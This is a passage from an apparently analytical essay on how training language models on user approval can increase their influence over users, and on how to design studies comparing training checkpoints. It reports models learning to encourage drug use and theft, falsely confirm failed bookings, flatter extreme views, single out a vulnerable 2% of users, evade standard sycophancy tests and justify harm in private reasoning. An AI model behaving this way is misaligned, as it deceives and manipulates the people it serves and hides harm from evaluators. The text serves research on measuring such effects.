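Part of the gap may also come from following instructions. Each model received one of eight persuasion strategies at random, and the later release's advantage was largest when the strategy was to supply facts and evidence. Under that instruction it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. Its claims were also much less accurate overall, by 12.5 points. Without an instruction to persuade, the gap might well be smaller. (The March release came before the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, so these figures don't measure that update's influence.)

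### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues rewarded approval, but their users were simulated by language models. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, another language model rated the replies as those users would, and the researchers trained the chat model on the ratings. They used the updated model in the next round.

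Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), makes replies labelled good more probable and replies labelled bad less probable. Unlike DPO, it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. They don't think the choice of method matters much, since a variant of another method gave similar results in early tests.

The conversations came from four settings:

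- *Therapy.* The user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and likes being encouraged.
- *Booking.* The user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see.
- *Advice.* The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decides.
- *Politics.* The user asks a question that reveals their political opinion.

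The original model behaved well, apart from some of its advice and a fair amount of political flattery. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and theft, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Training also increased problematic behaviour in the Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

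Only the advice setting recorded how the conversation influenced what users did, and training greatly increased the share who took the harmful action. In the therapy and politics settings, users already had the wish or opinion that the model learned to endorse, and nobody measured whether it became stronger. In the booking setting, a false confirmation would leave a real person with a false belief, but the recorded outcome was whether the model lied.

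That result depends on the researchers' choice to give simulated users a good experience when they took the harmful action, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model could therefore earn more approval by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. The experiment is strong evidence that training can teach a model to influence users when doing so raises its reward, even if the model was first trained to be safe. Because the users were simulated, it can't show whether influence would also raise ratings from real people.

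### Harm to a small minority of users

Williams and colleagues also tested the therapy setting with a mix of simulated users, because it is implausible that everyone rewards bad advice. Most of these users rated replies sensibly, while a vulnerable minority still rewarded harmful encouragement. The users' background descriptions typically made the vulnerable ones seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave appropriate advice to everyone else. This also happened when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

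An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose harmful encouragement wins approval from 90% of vulnerable users and 10% of others, while sound advice wins approval from 40% and 70%. With 2% of users vulnerable, the average approval rates are:

encourage everyone: 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.6%

advise everyone soundly: 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 70% = 69.4%

encourage only vulnerable users: 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 70% = 70.4%

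A model that tells the groups apart gains only one percentage point in overall approval, which a company watching its average ratings might hardly notice. But approval rises by 50 points in conversations with vulnerable users, so the training signal there is strong. An average measure of influence could also hide a large effect on these users. If they moved by 20 points and nobody else moved, the average would rise by 0.4.

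The split between users also provides a control that most checkpoint comparisons lack. Both groups talk to the same checkpoint, so if training had simply made the model more agreeable, it should have become more agreeable with both. Because its behaviour changed mainly towards the users who rewarded the change, the difference between the two groups' feedback is the natural explanation. Researchers working with real people could ask participants beforehand how much they rely on chatbots, then compare the rise in influence between those who rely on them more and those who rely on them less.

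Some evidence suggests that knowing about a user helps a model persuade them less than these results imply. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models a participant's initial attitude and the reasons for it, and in the later experiments also details such as age and party. This personalisation added only 0.4 points to attitude change. The two findings are compatible, because much the same facts may persuade most people about a policy, whereas Williams and colleagues made their two groups reward opposite replies. Targeting in a real product would depend on how sharply users differ in what they reward and on whether the conversation reveals those differences.

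### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often stayed close to those of the original model, even when all simulated users had rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users had, the scores were no different from the original model's. The tests didn't include the users and situations for which the models had learned harmful behaviour.

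Two attempts to prevent the harm made it harder to detect. In the first, the researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total in some runs. This did little to stop the harmful encouragement in the therapy setting, but it improved the test scores. In the second, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful before the model trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

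Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. They base this on reading examples rather than on a count, and such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

An influence study should give participants conversations like those that produced the reward. A model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from people seeking emotional support might be no more persuasive than before about an unrelated topic such as trams. Only the developer knows what the training conversations looked like, so an outside team could test a released checkpoint carefully and still miss a rise in influence that appears only in conversations like those.

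### Reactions collected from deployed chatbots

Meta's experiment with Love reactions used real users and a real product. Han and colleagues started from Llama 3 70B, already trained to follow instructions, and combined rewards for helpfulness, safety and Love reactions. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from paid annotators' judgements, and each kept the same weight in all three versions of the model. Even the version with no Love reward had therefore trained on human approval, so the experiment tests what users' reactions add to annotators' judgements. Each reward also had its own set of prompts, so raising the Love weight may have given real users' prompts more influence on the training.

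Because hearts are rare, Han and colleagues built a training set of a million replies in which 10% had received one. The reward model received each reply with up to ten preceding turns of conversation, so it could learn that different users like different things. A model would need that information for the targeting that Williams and colleagues describe. If 2% of the 100,000 hearts in the set came from vulnerable users, there would be 2,000 such examples. Han and colleagues did not report such targeting, and an average rate of hearts would not reveal it.

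The reward model predicted Love reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained for these reactions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in live reactions. Users gave Love reactions most often in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which they were bonding with the AI. The most visible change in the trained models was a more positive and bubbly tone. If the training influenced users, the effect is therefore more likely to appear in their mood and attachment than in their opinions about policy.

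Helpfulness scores fell as the Love weight increased, so greater ability would be unlikely to explain any rise in influence. Safety scores also fell. Users rarely tap a heart when a model refuses a request, so the reward model sometimes scored proper refusals poorly. A rise in influence could therefore come partly from fewer refusals.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention, meaning that a new user is still active in the second week. After adjusting for factors such as how much people used the assistant on their first day, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. If 30% of comparable users would otherwise have stayed, 8% higher odds means about 32%. But people who already like the assistant will both give more hearts and return more often, so the correlation doesn't show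 that responses that earn hearts make users more likely to stay.

Even if it did, the effect of the training would be tiny. Users give love reactions (hearts) to about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% rise in the strongest version means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, or 0.03 percentage points. If we take the retention figure at face value and assume it refers to the share of a user's messages, the odds of staying would rise by about 0.02%. The training may have left almost everyone's experience unchanged, but it may also have affected many people who never tap hearts, which counting hearts wouldn't detect.

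Other companies have rewarded continued use more directly. Williams and colleagues cite Irvine and colleagues (2023), at the chatbot company Chai, as a documented case of repeatedly deploying a model and retraining it on what users do. Retention is an even less direct measure of influence than a heart, since people may return only because the chatbot is good.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case in which a reward based on user feedback may have gone wrong in a product. Comparing the update with the model it replaced can't isolate the effect of rewarding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI made other changes at the same time. The evidence also covers only the model's behavior and doesn't measure changes in users' beliefs or moods.

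Companies could turn tests like Meta's into influence studies at modest cost. They already assign users to versions at random, and those versions can differ in only one reward. With users' consent, they could survey a random sample from each group before and after a conversation, asking about their mood, confidence in a decision or view on a question.

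## Differences in ability between checkpoints

Most feedback training makes a model more capable, although Meta's assistant became less helpful as the reward for Love reactions grew. A later checkpoint usually writes more fluently, answers the question more directly and stays on the subject, and any of these improvements can change a user's mind.

### Total and direct effects

Feedback training can increase a model's influence partly by improving its ability. People prefer clear, well-informed answers, so the model learns to write them, and users find such answers convincing. But people may also prefer answers that tell them they are right or sound confident. If so, the model learns flattery or overconfidence, which can change users' beliefs regardless of the answer's quality.

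The total effect of feedback training is the whole change in influence that it causes, by any route. The direct effect is the part that would remain if the training had left ability unchanged. In a simple model, F is 1 for the checkpoint trained on approval and 0 for a control-reward checkpoint from the same fork:

ability = starting ability + a × F

influence = constant + b × ability + c × F

total effect = a × b + c

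Suppose training on approval adds 10 points on a test of ability, each of those points adds 0.3 points of influence, and the direct effect, c, is 2 points. The total effect on influence is then 10 × 0.3 + 2 = 5 points. Comparing the two arms of the fork gives this total without any measurement of ability, but separating out the direct effect takes more work.

A company deciding whether to release a model needs the total effect, because its users will be exposed to every change that training made. Testing the claim that rewarding approval selects for influence itself requires the direct effect.

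The split also depends on what counts as ability. If ability includes knowing which argument will sway a hesitant voter, hardly anything is left to count as the direct effect. A workable rule is to count only skills that a model can show when nobody's opinion is at stake, such as recalling facts, writing coherently and following instructions.

### Why adjusting for ability can mislead

With only one checkpoint per arm, researchers can't control for ability by testing each checkpoint and adding its score to the regression that estimates influence. If, for example, everyone in the approval arm talks to a model that scores 72 and everyone in the control arm talks to one that scores 62, the regression can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the 10-point difference in ability. Researchers would need many checkpoints whose ability varies for reasons other than the reward.

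Researchers could instead score each conversation for coherence, which varies within an arm. But coherence also depends on the user. Suppose half of the users write careful messages and half write careless ones. Whichever checkpoint they talk to, the careful users, who know the subject well, move by 2 points and the careless ones move by 8, so both checkpoints have an average influence of 5 points. The weaker checkpoint stays coherent only with careful users, while the stronger one stays coherent with everyone. If researchers compare only the coherent conversations, the weaker checkpoint scores 2 and the stronger one 5, and they report a direct effect of 3 points that doesn't exist.

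Random assignment had made the two groups of users alike, but selecting conversations by something that happened afterward undid this. Adding the coherence score to a regression can cause the same bias, which is then harder to notice.

The choice of ability test can also make the adjusted figure too high or too low. If the test covers factual recall but not clear explanation, gains in clarity will be counted as a direct effect. If the test is a language model's rating of helpfulness, and that model rates a confident tone highly, the adjustment will remove some of the persuasion researchers wanted to find. Adjusting for what users thought before the conversation is much safer, because neither the training nor the conversation can have changed it.

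### The 2024 scaling study

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to relate ability to persuasion. It varied the size of the model and kept the later training the same. The study used 24 models to write 720 political messages of about 200 words, then asked each of 25,982 American adults for their views on one of ten policies. Most participants had just read one of these messages, some had read one written by a human, and a control group had read nothing.

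Two of the models were commercial. The other 22 were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the base version of each open model the same instruction tuning on the same 10,000 examples, so they compared 22 SFT checkpoints with no feedback training.

A message from a model of average size moved people by 5.8 points. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size added about 0.9 points and multiplying it by ten added 2.9. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the two commercial models, were not significantly more persuasive than an open model with 7 billion parameters.

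To find out why larger models were more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message a task score, with one point each for being legible, staying on the subject and arguing for the intended side. They estimated that models averaging 2 points or less were not persuasive, and that persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness. When they adjusted for the task score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

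The 2024 abstract therefore states that completing the task "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage. In the journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) call task completion only a potential mediator. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and they had not randomly assigned task scores to models, so the score might only correlate with whatever persuades people. Both versions include this warning, but the later one rightly gives it much more weight, since the analysis adjusts for a variable measured after training.

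The models are now old, and a single message doesn't represent a conversation well. The finding still supports the view that a difference in influence between the base and SFT checkpoints mostly reflects basic competence. The two commercial models had the maximum task score in 2024. If the SFT and feedback-trained checkpoints also reach it, this basic competence can't explain a difference in influence between them.

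Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a pilot that comes closer to comparing training stages. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples from each of three public datasets, then compared the three resulting models with Meta's assistant version, which had much more post-training. Among 2,325 participants, the four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, but a pilot of that size could easily have missed a gap of a point or two.

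Other kinds of ability may matter more in conversation. In their later experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues again gave a set of open models identical fine-tuning, and found that ten times as much computing power in pretraining increased persuasion by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3). Among models with their developers' own post-training, the increase was 0.3 points, which was not clearly different from zero (−1.2 to 1.9). The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok 3 (9.1), although both are probably considerably larger.

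Size is thus a poor predictor of how much finished models influence people. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor, explaining an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions and 75% among models with developers' post-training. Feedback training could make a model use its ability to recall many relevant facts more readily, without teaching it anything about changing minds.

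### How firmly a model holds its answer

Ability, or at least confidence, also distorts automated tests of sycophancy, which usually count how often a model changes a correct answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao and colleagues point out that this count mixes how far a user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. They separate the two with these quantities:

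gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A is correct. An SFT checkpoint gives A a probability of 73%, a log-odds gap of 1, and the feedback-trained checkpoint gives it 98%, a gap of 3.9. The user says "I think the answer is B", which shifts both models toward B by 2. The SFT checkpoint's gap falls to −1, so it flips to B. The feedback-trained checkpoint's gap falls to 1.9, so it still prefers A, with a probability of 87%. Even a shift of 3 would not have flipped it. A test that counted only flips would therefore rate the feedback-trained checkpoint as less sycophantic, even if the user's opinion had moved it as far as the SFT checkpoint, or further.

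Yao and colleagues applied this to their 13 checkpoints, all of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence suggesting an answer, and read the probability of each letter directly. Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second by two to twenty, but raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions by a few points at most. Within a checkpoint, the shift caused by "I think the answer is X" differed by at most a factor of two or three between answers with small and large leads, while the leads themselves varied much more. Post-trained models therefore changed their answers less often largely because their leads were larger, which also makes them harder to correct when they are wrong.

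The base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind, a base model and its released descendant gave the same result in 196 of 200 cases. Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't claim that B is correct, moved the models at least half as far as a professor's statement that the answer was B.

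Yao and colleagues found that released models gave way to a user's objection more often than base models, even when they held their answers about equally firmly. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models rarely abandoned the fifth of their answers they held most firmly, whereas the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of theirs. This is the kind of evidence needed to show a direct effect, but the difference can't be attributed to approval in particular. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the SFT checkpoint gave way most and DPO reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 the problem grew at every stage after SFT.

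*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) makes a larger comparison, covering 56 models. On questions that both versions of a model answered correctly under neutral conditions, instruction-tuned versions flipped 16.3% of the time and base versions 23.3%. The gain came from firmness but was inconsistent across models, and small instruction-tuned models were sometimes much worse than their base versions.

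De Marez and colleagues also show that the choice of scale can change the conclusion. Pressure moved the instruction-tuned versions further in raw log-probabilities, but their log-probability gaps were also spread about four times as widely, and relative to that spread they were not detectably easier to move. Researchers comparing pushes between checkpoints should report both raw and relative values, because raw values determine whether an answer flips, while relative values indicate whether the model has become more sensitive for its level of confidence.

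### How firmly users hold their opinions

In these tests users influence models, but the same reasoning applies when models influence users. For example, every user might lean against the tram line, half of them with a gap of 0.3 and half with a gap of 1.5. If the SFT checkpoint pushes everyone by 0.5 and the feedback-trained one by 1, both win over only the half who were nearly undecided. Researchers who asked only "Would you vote for the tram?" would find 50% support with either checkpoint, although the push had doubled. If the nearly undecided half had instead started with a gap of 0.8, support would have been 0% with the SFT checkpoint and 50% with the feedback-trained one.

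A rating from 0 to 100 records more information than a yes or no, but two people who both answer 30 may differ greatly in how certain they are. Researchers can ask users how certain they are before the conversation, group them by their answers, and compare the checkpoints within each group.

In the experiments against debaters and laypeople, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders varied with users' initial agreement and knowledge. The advantage was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). The researchers suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to increase their agreement.

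The choice of scale also affects which changes in users' ratings count as larger. If the ratings are probabilities, a move from 50% to 60% is larger in percentage points than a move from 90% to 95%, but smaller in log-odds (0.41 against 0.75). When two checkpoints are compared on the same claim, randomly assigning enough users to each keeps chance differences in their initial certainty small. Random assignment doesn't make results for different claims comparable, because people may be much surer about one claim than another.

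### Ways of holding ability constant

One remedy is to use only questions that both checkpoints get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did for their false positive rates. The later checkpoint may still write more coherent arguments, as it did in their reading task. The remaining questions are also unusually hard and may be few. If the SFT checkpoint is wrong on 40% of questions and the later one on 15%, at least 85% of the questions drop out. De Marez and colleagues faced a similar limit with questions that both models got right. Their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models had 28,704 paired observations but only 87 distinct questions.

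Researchers could address more of the problem by comparing checkpoints from an approval run and a control run rewarded for correctness that score the same on a set of ability tests. However, equal scores don't guarantee equal ability in conversation. The control may explain itself worse, as Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-trained models did, which would make the approval-trained checkpoint look more manipulative than it is. Because researchers would choose the matched checkpoints after training, they should fix the tests and the matching rule in advance, and also report the comparison at equal amounts of training.

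Researchers could also give every checkpoint the same facts. For the tram, this might be a sheet with eight facts on cost, routes and passenger numbers, and an instruction to use nothing else. Any remaining difference in influence would come from how the model selected, ordered and framed the facts, or from flattery and tone. This removes differences in recall, which matter because persuasion closely follows the number of claims. But if approval had taught the model to overwhelm people with evidence, the fact sheet would prevent it from doing so, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the reward had no direct effect. Checkpoints also differ in how well they obey the instruction, so researchers have to count the claims that aren't on the sheet.

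Matching the length of answers causes a similar problem. To match elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI model write messages of about 55 words instead of 294 and wait about 92 seconds before each one. Its influence fell by 4.2 points, which erased its advantage over coached debaters. Conversations had about as many turns as before, but the number of checkable claims in each fell from roughly 37 to 12. Because length and speed changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, nor can it separate the effect of padding from that of content. In a statistical model that included both claims and words, claims had the stronger association with influence. Limiting two checkpoints to the same answer length may therefore leave one making more claims than the other, and a checkpoint that learned to write long answers may do unusually badly under the limit.

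### Influence towards true and false claims

A better test compares how well each checkpoint convinces people of true claims and of false ones. Greater knowledge should help a model convince people of true claims more than false ones, while learning to win people over regardless of the evidence should help it with both.

Researchers could pick factual questions with two plausible answers, such as whether a city's tram carried more or fewer passengers in its first year than planners forecast. They would randomly assign the model to argue for the true or the false answer, and tell users the truth afterwards. Each question has both a true and a false target, so the subject is the same for both. The table gives invented results for an SFT checkpoint and two possible feedback-trained ones.

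| Checkpoint | Influence towards true claims | Influence towards false claims | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Feedback-trained, first possibility | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Feedback-trained, second possibility | 11 | 16 | 13.5 |

Although the averages are almost the same, 16 and 10 suggest that the model became more able, and 11 and 16 suggest that it learned to persuade. Neither reading is certain.

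Feedback training could also produce 16 and 10 by making the model more persuasive in general while teaching it to refuse, or add warnings, when asked to defend something false. This would hide the increase on false claims. Leaving out conversations with refusals would not solve the problem, because that again selects conversations by something that happened after training. Alternatively, the model may have learned to make many claims and found more material when defending something true.

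The 11 and 16 might come from better instruction-following. Perhaps the SFT checkpoint kept conceding that the false answer was wrong, while the later one kept arguing for it as instructed. Han and colleagues found that rewards based on user reactions can also discourage refusals, which would raise influence towards false claims without any new persuasive skill. Users' starting beliefs could also explain the results. If most people already believe the true answer, they have much more room to move away from it than towards it. Researchers can reduce this problem by running a pilot and keeping questions on which people start out evenly divided.

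If influence rose to 16 for both kinds of claim, the test would not distinguish general fluency from learned persuasion. That result is quite plausible, because people seem to be poor at telling good evidence from bad. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive impact, and that people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. A capable model that invents evidence may therefore be as persuasive for a false claim as for a true one.

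Greater ability doesn't reliably make a model more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that among open models with identical fine-tuning, larger ones made a higher share of accurate claims. But in one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a small Llama model, while the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.5. The true-versus-false test therefore measures a model's honesty as well as its ability.

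Nobody seems to have run this test on checkpoints from different training stages. Its main practical drawback is that it measures persuasion the model was prompted to attempt. Researchers could instead let the model choose a side, then sort the conversations by whether that side was true. But training also affects which side a model chooses, so the true and false groups would no longer contain the same questions for each checkpoint.

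The test is most informative when it includes a control-reward arm. Suppose a copy trained on correctness has an influence of 16 points towards true claims and 10 towards false ones, while a copy trained on approval has 11 and 16. Compared with rewarding correctness, rewarding approval raised influence towards false claims by 6 points and lowered influence towards true ones by 5. These are total effects from a randomised comparison, so they need no adjustment for ability. Greater general fluency would have raised both kinds of influence, so it is a poor explanation for the pattern. Differences in refusals could still explain it, so researchers should count how often each copy declined to argue for its assigned side.

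## Putting early checkpoints in front of people

All of these comparisons require that researchers can obtain the checkpoints and that people will hold a proper conversation with each one. Both are difficult with checkpoints from the middle of training.

### Getting hold of the checkpoints

Commercial developers usually release only the finished model. An outside team that wants checkpoints from every stage of a model's training therefore has to use open suites such as OLMo and Tülu 3, which are smaller than the leading commercial models and trained differently. Results from these suites may not hold for ChatGPT, whose reward has at times included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

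Outside testers sometimes work with unfinished commercial models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving selected teams secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5 to test for dangerous capabilities. But "early" may only mean shortly before release, and an influence study needs the SFT checkpoint from before feedback training began.

Wider access seemed likely in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading AI companies to host "embedded" outside evaluators with employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

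Outside evaluators will see some of OpenAI's intermediate checkpoints. The company signed agreements with four organisations in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its list of what they may receive, including model checkpoints and training data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that allow METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will receive selected checkpoints and records of interventions during training. Those records would be almost as useful to an influence study as the checkpoints, because they show what else changed between one checkpoint and the next.

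Anthropic's plans are less definite. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can "watch models take shape in training", but also that no standards yet exist for what they should have access to. This implies that evaluators can see something of unfinished models, but it doesn't promise them any particular checkpoint.

OpenAI's four announced assignments cover sabotage by models, misbehaviour during training, the models' internal workings and the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and none involves ordinary users. Permission to query a checkpoint inside the company is also much narrower than permission to connect it to a thousand paid participants. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, called the assessors' scopes "very narrow" in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be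 enough* (2026). Contract terms could also limit what assessors publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

A study could still work within these limits if the company kept its weights and ran the conversations on its own servers. The evaluators would control the comparison by registering the plan, assigning users to arms at random, and giving the company only code names for the users. The company would have to agree in advance that the evaluators could publish the result, whatever it was.

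### Making a base model hold a conversation

A base model continues text, so researchers have to give it a text in which the natural continuation is a reply.

The simplest method is to write a transcript with a label for each speaker and stop after the assistant's label. The base model fills in the reply, but it may go on to write the user's next message, so the software has to cut it off at the next label. If the transcript's heading describes a conversation with a helpful assistant, the model will draw on the examples of assistants in its pretraining data, whereas a heading about two neighbours arguing over a tram would probably produce blunter replies. Every heading puts the base model in a particular role, so the results always describe its behaviour in that role.

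Researchers can get better answers from a base model by putting worked examples ahead of the user's message. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this with a method called URIAL, using one, three or eight requests with answers rewritten in a suitable style. These prompts took up 543, 1,011 or 2,026 tokens. With them, the base model Mistral 7B had an average quality score of 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's own SFT version. To continue a conversation, researchers can append the earlier messages and replies as further examples.

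Putting example answers in the prompt narrows the gap in competence that makes base models poor comparisons, but the model also copies the examples' manner. If each answer opens with a compliment, the base model will start complimenting people, and some of its measured influence will come from whoever wrote the prompt. Researchers could check this by trying warm examples with one group of users and curt examples with another. Eight examples would also fill about half of Llama 2's context window, leaving less room for the conversation. A model that answers a single request well may still lose track of a conversation after ten minutes.

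Light SFT is the most reliable way to get a usable conversation partner from a base model. Hackenburg and colleagues used it in their 2024 scaling study, where it suited their aim of comparing models of different sizes. In a comparison of training stages, however, it turns the base arm into a second SFT arm. The gap between that arm and the developer's SFT checkpoint would show what the developer's larger set of examples added, but not how influential the model was before it learned to be an assistant.

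Whichever method they choose for the base model, researchers must decide whether to use it for the other checkpoints too. In the tram example, the base model had 1 point of influence and the SFT checkpoint had 4. Suppose the base model used a transcript and the SFT checkpoint used its native chat format. If another group of users talks to the SFT checkpoint through the transcript and its influence is only 2.5 points, half of the 3-point gap came from the format.

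The transcript figure gives the fairer comparison of the two sets of weights because both run under the same prompt, while the native figure is closer to what users of a product would experience. A shared transcript can hide the effects of later training, because a model may show its trained habits less in a format it didn't train on. A study that includes the base model should therefore run the later checkpoints in both formats if it can recruit enough users.

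Starting the study from the SFT checkpoint mostly avoids this problem. SFT and feedback-trained copies from the same fork already take turns in conversation and can use the same chat format, without examples or a special heading. Base models are still worth running through automated tests, but their conversations with people are so hard to interpret that most studies would do better to assign those participants to a control-reward arm.

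### Users who notice, and users who leave

Participants can suspect that they have a bad checkpoint even if they aren't told which one it is. Someone who gets two muddled answers may discount everything that follows, and the checkpoint then has less influence partly because the person no longer trusts it. Researchers can limit this by telling everyone the same thing, for instance that they will talk to one of several versions of an AI system, without mentioning that some are older. At the end, they can ask participants which kind of version they thought they had. The answers show how well the blinding worked, but researchers shouldn't use them to adjust the results, because the conversation itself affects what people guess.

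A more serious problem is that some people quit the study. Suppose 80% of users are patient and would move by 5 points with either the SFT or the feedback-trained checkpoint, while the other 20% are impatient and wouldn't move with either. The true influence of each checkpoint is then 4 points. If the impatient users quit when given the duller SFT checkpoint but stay with the livelier feedback-trained one, the measured influence among those who remain is 5 points for SFT and 4 for feedback training. The researchers would report that feedback training had reduced influence, when it had only kept more people in the study.

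The remedy is to analyse people by the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they finished the conversation. For this to work, people must be able to leave the chat without leaving the study. A user who gives up after one message should go straight to the final question and receive full payment for answering it. The result measures the influence of being given the checkpoint, including any effect of how well it holds people's attention.

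Some people will close the window without answering anything. For them, researchers can work out how much the missing answers could matter. Say each arm of the tram study has 300 people. In the SFT arm, 270 give a final rating, averaging 55 out of 100. In the feedback arm, 285 do, averaging 61. The observed difference is 6 points. The lowest possible difference assumes that everyone missing from the feedback arm would have answered 0 and everyone missing from the SFT arm 100:

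lowest = (0.95 × 61 + 0.05 × 0) − (0.90 × 55 + 0.10 × 100) = 57.95 − 59.5 = −1.55

highest = (0.95 × 61 + 0.05 × 100) − (0.90 × 55 + 0.10 × 0) = 62.95 − 49.5 = 13.45

These worst-case bounds require no assumptions about who left, but they are wide. Their width is the length of the scale times the sum of the two missing shares, here 100 × (0.10 + 0.05), or 15 points. Even modest dropout can therefore leave the direction of an effect unproven.

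Researchers can get narrower bounds if they assume that anyone who would stay with the SFT checkpoint would also stay with the feedback-trained one. The feedback arm's 285 people then include about 270 who would have stayed with either checkpoint and about 15 who stayed only because they got the feedback-trained one. The researchers can't identify those 15, so they calculate the arm's mean twice, once without the 15 highest ratings and once without the 15 lowest. If the highest 15 average 100 and the lowest 15 average 10, removing the highest gives a mean of 58.8 and removing the lowest gives 63.8. The difference from the SFT arm therefore lies between 3.8 and 8.8 points. This range applies only to people who would have stayed with either checkpoint.

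The assumption could fail if feedback training drives away even a few users, such as those who can't stand compliments. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment enjoyed the more flattering chatbot less.

Real studies don't provide a firm rule for predicting which arm will lose more people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a seven-day experiment, 23% of the people assigned to use a chatbot dropped out, compared with 14% of a control group that only had to answer a few questions a day. The paper notes that this imbalance doesn't affect the change in loneliness within the chatbot group. That is true in that the calculation uses only one group, but it still describes only people who stayed, and anyone who found the chatbot useless had a reason to leave. If a checkpoint comparison lost people at those two rates, its worst-case bounds would span 37% of the scale.

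### Filters

An SFT checkpoint may have had little safety training and a base model none, so researchers need to catch dangerous replies before participants read them. They would usually use a second model that checks each reply and replaces it with a fixed message if it finds a problem.

Every arm should have the same filter, though it will affect some arms more than others. Suppose it blocks 8% of the SFT checkpoint's replies and 2% of the feedback-trained checkpoint's. In a conversation with ten replies, about 57% of the SFT checkpoint's users would see the fixed message at least once, compared with 18% of the feedback-trained checkpoint's users. The SFT checkpoint would look evasive, and its influence would probably fall. Researchers therefore need to report how often the filter blocked a reply, keep the blocked replies for analysis, and choose subjects that rarely trigger it, such as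 trams rather than medication. The filter should block only dangerous replies, because softening overconfident claims or removing flattery would remove part of the effect under study.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had a person check everything their models wrote, but the people they tried to persuade did not know they were in a study. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes how the team posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, between November 2024 and March 2025. People there post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a comment that shifts their view.

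The team randomly assigned 1,061 posts to three conditions and commented on each post. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. The third condition used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had earned a delta. For each post, the software generated 16 replies and another model chose one through a knockout tournament.

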